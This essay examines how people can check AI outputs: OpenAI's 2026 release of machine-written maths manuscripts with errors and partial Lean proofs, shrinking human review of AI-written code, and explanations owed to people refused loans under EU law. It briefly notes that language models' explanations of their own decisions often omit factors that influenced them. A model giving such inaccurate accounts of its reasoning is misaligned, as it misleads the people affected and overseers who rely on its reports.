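On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model was given. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that only 127 of the 372 had Lean code at release. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal proof, which would be about 156 of 372. OpenAI had promised to keep adding formal proofs, which could explain the increase, but the two figures may also count different things.

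OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that some results without a formal proof could contain errors. It withdrew three of them a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts.

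By the end of November, mathematicians had independently confirmed few of the remaining results. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought seven were notable, only one of which had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) studied 38 of the 372 families of results and lists several headline proofs that it did not check, including one on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers. It also found proofs that rely on other unverified manuscripts, as the two dependent papers did before anyone found the sign error.

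*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI-based system for refereeing papers, examined eleven OpenAI preprints, including one on the Kakeya problem in four dimensions, and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. This suggests that the model's unformalised proofs often contain errors, many of which can be repaired, at least in preprints prominent enough to attract this attention.

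The best-known claim concerns the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the function has no zeros with real part above 1/2. OpenAI's manuscript claims that there are none above 7/8, and the repository includes a Lean version. Other researchers have since built on the argument. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowers the limit below 7/8 and also has Lean proofs. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) uses a different method and reaches a weaker limit of 599/600. AI models helped with both papers, so neither is independent human confirmation, but the result now has more support than most other results in the release.

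A manuscript can be hard to assess even when it comes with a Lean proof. *« De la pure folie »* (2026) reports complaints that the Lean code takes a long time to evaluate and sometimes disagrees with the papers. Thezvi argues that the proofs must be fairly sound, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few have. That is some evidence, but it is weaker if experts can't follow the text. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

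### Answers that nothing can check so cleanly

Most questions people ask AI systems have no equivalent of the kernel. A biopsy can confirm some diagnoses, but many illnesses have no decisive test, and doctors often have to start treatment before they are sure. Someone can add up the costs in a business plan without learning whether customers will come. People can eventually check a forecast, but only after they have had to act on it. A user may still be able to check parts of such answers, such as a quotation or a drug's maximum dose, but confirming those parts does not confirm the conclusion.

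Software falls between these cases and mathematics. Programmers can prove in Lean that a program meets a specification, but somebody has to write the specification, and it can be wrong, like any other formal statement. More often, they run tests and ask a colleague to read each proposed change, called a pull request, before adding it to the product.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what AI tools did to this second step at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI. Their number had grown to 3.1 times the level of early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times:

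| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss faults nobody has found yet and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The study covers one company, which had given its developers unlimited access to AI tools. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source software, where projects closed most pull requests written jointly by people and AI without an explicit review.

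An AI review of AI-written code is useful, but the reviewer can also be wrong, so a company that relies on it needs evidence of how often the reviewer is right. In a mathematical example from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof of a conjecture about two families of mathematical bases, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof.

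### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians argued about proofs that nobody could read long before language models wrote any. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that four colours are enough for any map, which Kempe had failed to prove. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer then showed that a four-colouring of a certain smaller map could be extended to the original map, so the arrangement could not occur there. The calculation took about 1,200 hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

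The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem meant changing the concept of proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it works. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part, so belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence that computers are reliable, as belief in a laboratory result rests on the instruments. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon, who begins to leave out his longer proofs and just assures the others that he has verified them. They trust him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same logical form, although people have better grounds for trusting computers.

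Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. He held that a proof too long to survey is still a proof, and that the computer only gave mathematicians a new way to find out that they had one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that the dependence on evidence was not new. Anyone who multiplies large numbers on paper relies on her memory and attention, and she too must judge from experience how reliable they are.

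In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four colour theorem in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. It covered both the part that Appel and Haken's readers had checked by hand and the part that needed a computer. Doubters could now trust one small, general checker, which mathematicians also use for unrelated theorems, instead of special-purpose programs and hundreds of pages of detailed argument. Tymoczko's point still holds in principle, because accepting the theorem still depends on a machine working properly, but this is now a weaker reason for doubt than the risk of error in a long proof on paper. OpenAI's formal proofs have the same advantage, since anyone can run the checker. Its unformalised manuscripts do provide an argument, unlike Simon, but a reader who can't follow one has little more than the company's word to rely on.

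### After correctness is settled

Gonthier's proof left the theorem as hard to understand as before. In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), the geometer William Thurston wrote that the controversy over Appel and Haken's work arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He thought doubts about the proof's correctness played little part. In his view, mathematicians succeed when they advance human understanding of mathematics, and proving theorems is only one way to do that.

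Thurston had seen results accumulate without understanding. Early in his career he proved several theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years mathematicians were advising each other to avoid the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out", although plenty of interesting questions remained. He blamed this partly on his papers, which recorded the results but did little to convey how he thought about them. Critics of OpenAI fear the same effect on a larger scale. *Slopocalypse*, a blog post on the October release, argues that solved problems are only a proxy for new understanding, and that OpenAI has produced the solutions without the understanding.

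A familiar sum shows what understanding adds to a correct proof. The whole numbers from 1 to *n* add up to n(n + 1)/2. One proof checks that the formula works for 1, and that if it works for any number it also works for the next:

n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2

Another proof writes the sum forwards and then backwards underneath. Each of the *n* columns adds up to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n + 1). Lean would accept both proofs, but the first requires knowing the formula in advance, while the second shows where the formula comes from and why there is a 2 in it. The second method also works for other sums. In 3 + 7 + 11 + … + 39, each of the ten columns adds up to 42, so the total is half of 420, or 210.

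Someone may need to know only that a result is true. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) uses OpenAI's claim about the zeta function to improve the estimate of a constant that is zero exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. It assumes the claim without examining the proof, so any correct proof of the claim would be enough to establish the bound. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* needed the proof itself, because it got below 7/8 by changing quantities that OpenAI's proof had fixed.

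This kind of transfer may not require a person to understand the argument, since Codex helped search for the improved bounds. If AI systems can extend each other's proofs and a kernel can check the results, the number of reliable theorems could grow with little human understanding of them. Thurston would not have counted that alone as progress. But some theorems may have no proof a person could understand, and the four-colour theorem may be one of them. In that case, insisting on an explanation would mean giving up a truth that mathematicians have good reason to accept.

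## What explanations do for the people who receive them

A mathematician who accepts a theorem because a proof checker verified it gives up only some understanding. A rejected loan applicant has no such check. Even if the refusal was sound, she may want to dispute it or find out what to change before she applies again. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) criticizes researchers on explainable AI for pursuing incompatible goals under one name. Some want users to trust a system, some want to help developers find faults, and others want to satisfy regulators. Even the people involved in a single loan application need different things from an explanation.

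### One refused loan

Suppose Ana, who is 24, asks a bank for €10,000. The bank's model estimates a 12 per cent chance that she will default, and the bank refuses anyone above 8 per cent. Its staff then run the model again several times, changing one entry in her file each time:

| Change to Ana's file | Estimated risk of default |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| No missed payment on record | 7% |
| Debt repayments of €500 a month instead of €700 | 7.5% |
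| Three years in her job instead of 14 months | 9% |
| Age 40 instead of 24 | 7.8% |

To decide whether to rely on the estimate, the loan officer needs to know how accurate the model has been for applicants like Ana, whether the entries are correct, and what information the model lacked. For example, Ana may have told the officer that she starts a better-paid job next month. The table shows the officer which entries are worth checking, but little else.

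To contest the refusal, Ana needs to know which data the bank used and which entries were decisive. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, she can make her case with the second row. The last row might support a complaint of age discrimination.

Buijsman argues that data and performance figures are not enough when a person accepts all the facts but disputes the reasoning. Ana might agree that she has been in her job for only 14 months but object to the bank counting this against her, because she left her last job for a promotion. The table doesn't answer that objection. A map of the model's activations might not answer it either, since it would show how the model uses the entry but not whether the bank should count it against her. The bank would do better to show her how often people who changed jobs for a promotion have defaulted.

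The rows about Ana's debts and her age are both true, but only the one about her debts helps her decide what to change. She also needs to know how long the advice will hold, because the bank may retrain the model before she returns. The rerun changed only one number in her file, but in practice she might have to spend her savings to pay off the debt, which could raise the estimate again. A promise to approve her if she meets stated conditions would help her more than a description of the model.

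Assigning responsibility for a wrongful refusal mostly requires records of who entered the missed payment, who set the limit at 8 per cent, who tested the model, and whether the officer could overrule it. If the data were right and everyone followed the procedure, but the model still gave a high estimate to a kind of applicant who rarely defaults, its developers may need to examine its inner workings. Buijsman sees some promise in tools that find the parts of a network behind a fault, but the effects of altering those parts are still hard to predict.

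### Whether explanations improve decisions

Most experiments concern how people decide when to follow a system's advice, as a loan officer must. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative and to answer questions from a law school admission test. Participants received advice, with or without explanations, from a system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

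Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Adding explanations made no significant difference. The experiments used many different tasks and kinds of explanation, so some explanations may still help.

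Many chatbots now show their reasoning while they work, which gives users far more to read than the explanations in most earlier experiments did. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested how this affects people who have information the model lacks. They recruited 752 people online to act as hiring managers and paid them for each correct decision. Participants studied ten past decisions and then judged 40 candidates. They decided on each candidate first on their own and again after seeing a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

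For the first 20 candidates, participants and the model had the same ratings, for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula for the correct answer. The researchers told them that the model did not have this rating. Before each recommendation, one group saw only the words "AI is thinking", another saw a brief version of the model's reasoning, and the third saw an extensive version.

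| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the model, last 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

The extra rating helped everyone, but it helped less when participants could see the model's reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning kept people from using what they knew themselves. Part of the difference may instead be because the groups that saw the reasoning started from a higher level, since it slightly raised their accuracy for the first 20 candidates, when following the model was a good idea. The agreement rates for the last 20 are stronger evidence of misplaced trust, because the researchers designed the task so that people with the extra rating would be more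 accurate than the model.

Reading the reasoning did not help because an argument about a candidate's education and experience can be faultless and still lead to the wrong recommendation if personality fit decides the case. Nothing in the argument would alert the reader to the missing factor. Ana's loan officer has the same problem if she knows about the new job and the model does not. However, the experiment was artificial. The participants were not professional recruiters, the correct answers came from a formula, and nobody could ask the model whether it had considered a particular fact.

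Explanations have helped in some experiments. Buijsman describes one by Spatola (2024), in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept doing so after its accuracy fell. The more they had relied on it while it was accurate, the worse they did afterwards.

Buijsman also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025), who designed explanations to make the system's answers easier to check. These explanations reduced overreliance and improved performance. In the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people had to find the way out of a maze. If an AI system marks its route, a person can check the answer by following the line, which takes much less effort than solving a difficult maze. The explanation works because it makes a wrong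 answer easy to spot. A paragraph on why Ana is a poor risk doesn't give the officer a similar way to check the system's answer.

In several other experiments, people who saw scores for the importance of each input, or examples of what would have changed the output, used the system only slightly better or no better. Buijsman replies that these people also could not predict the system's outputs any better, so they had probably not understood it, and the experiments provide little evidence about the value of understanding. This is a fair point about those experiments, but if every explanation that fails to help is assumed to have produced no understanding, no experiment could show that understanding is useless. The results with mazes and puzzles support his view better.

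### Whether people have a right to an explanation

An organisation might owe people explanations even if explanations never improved its decisions. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues for this in "The Right to Explanation" (2022), based on people's interest in informed self-advocacy, which is roughly the ability to look after their own interests when dealing with organisations that have power over them. On Buijsman's account of her view, people need to know the rules in advance to pursue their goals within them. Ana does this if she pays off a debt before applying. After a decision, people need to be able to hold somebody to account for a mistake or an unfair rule. They can't do either of these things if the organisation decides by an opaque algorithm and explains nothing.

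Vredenburgh asks organisations to explain how their rules led to a decision and why those rules are justified. Neither explanation has to describe every step of the computation. Her argument is strongest where people can't avoid the organisation, as with a welfare office, and weaker where they can easily go elsewhere. Ana may have other banks to try, but she has less choice than it seems if they all buy their scores from the same company.

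As a less demanding alternative, an organisation could publish what its system is meant to achieve, how the developers turned that goal into something measurable, how well the system performs and how people can complain. Buijsman, who has proposed such a scheme, thinks it would let people challenge the use of the system as a whole. It would not help Ana show that the system went wrong in her case.

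The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argued in 2021 for a legal duty to explain, basing it on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that those who exercise political power must justify it with reasons that citizens of differing beliefs could accept. Maclure extends this requirement to any organisation that uses algorithms to make decisions affecting people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. He also answers the objection that human minds are just as opaque. Nobody has to trust a judge's insight into her own mind, because hearings, written rulings and appeals bring reasons into the open. He thinks nothing similar exists for opaque AI.

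Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, replies that medicine already has such institutions. In Canada, for example, developers may have to take a new AI tool through ethical review, clinical trials and a regulator's assessment of its safety and efficacy before doctors can use it. Provincial officials may then weigh its cost and quality before paying for it. They can all give public reasons for allowing the tool, as they can for a drug whose mechanism nobody knows. Requiring knowledge of how a treatment works would rule out much of ordinary medicine, but opaque AI can meet the standard of public reason if that standard requires only a justification for using the treatment.

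Da Silva adds that a strict requirement might do harm. He cites Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), who found that people using a simple, readable model were worse at noticing its large mistakes. This complicates Rudin's case for readable models, although her main concern is that experts should be able to inspect a model before anyone uses it. Da Silva says his own conclusion applies at least to lower-risk tools, and he admits that not every AI tool passes through every stage of review.

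His reply is convincing for a system that reads scans, because patient and doctor both want the right diagnosis and the review shows that the system usually gives it. It is less convincing when an organisation refuses people something. Reliabilists rely on evidence such as a bank model's overall accuracy, but Ana cannot tell from that whether the model made a mistake about her. Da Silva also discusses how health services ration treatment, and accepts a standard that requires a chance to appeal. A patient could appeal without an explanation if a doctor then looked at her case afresh, but she would have to guess what evidence to bring.

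### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

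For years lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and claimed that any further detail was a trade secret. But the information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted its assessment.

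The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the company used. A complex formula does not meet this standard, nor does a detailed description of every step, and a company cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Ana's table is roughly this kind of explanation. If a company believes the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

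A bank might try to avoid these duties by having an employee sign off on every refusal, since Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. But in December 2023, in a case about the German scoring company SCHUFA, the Court had already held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. Article 22 would therefore still apply if the employee nearly always followed the model.

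Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output. It applies to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those in critical infrastructure. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The person affected can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Her claim is against the deployer, the organisation that used the system (such as Ana's bank), not the company that built it. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

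In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on the 27th, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the regulation postponed the rules in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The postponement does not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. That chapter has no date of its own, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies, which the amended Article 113 keeps, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since that date.

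It is less clear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. Ana could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, which already exists. Article 113 does not resolve the question. The GDPR right is a safer basis for her claim for now, because the amended AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

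### Whether the model could write the explanation itself

Suppose Ana's bank uses a language model to decide on applications and sends her the model's explanation for refusing hers: her short time in her job makes her income uncertain. The explanation is concise and intelligible, but the Court asked for the procedure actually applied, and models' explanations often leave out factors that influenced their decisions. The judgment does not discuss models' reports about themselves, but its wording suggests that a false explanation fails the legal test however reasonable it sounds, just as the claim about equal weighting did not explain the Austrian refusal.

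The bank could check the model's explanation by rerunning the application several times with a longer time in the job. If the model then approves the loan in nearly every run, the bank has good evidence that this entry caused the refusal. The law would not require the model's sentence to be grounded, meaning caused by the process it describes, because the bank's duty concerns what the explanation tells Ana and not how it was produced. But the evidence would come from the reruns, and the model would only have supplied the wording.

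Rerunning the model can more easily confirm an influence that its explanation includes than find one that the explanation omits. If Ana applied with a form, the bank can vary each entry separately. But if she applied by letter, the model might have responded to her spelling, her surname or a remark about her family, and there is no complete list of features to vary. A bank that lets a language model decide from such letters may be unable to tell applicants what the law entitles them to know. A deployer's duty under Article 86 is easier to meet, because the bank can use its own records to describe the model's part in the decision. But the main elements of the decision are harder to explain if the officer did little more than accept the model's recommendation.
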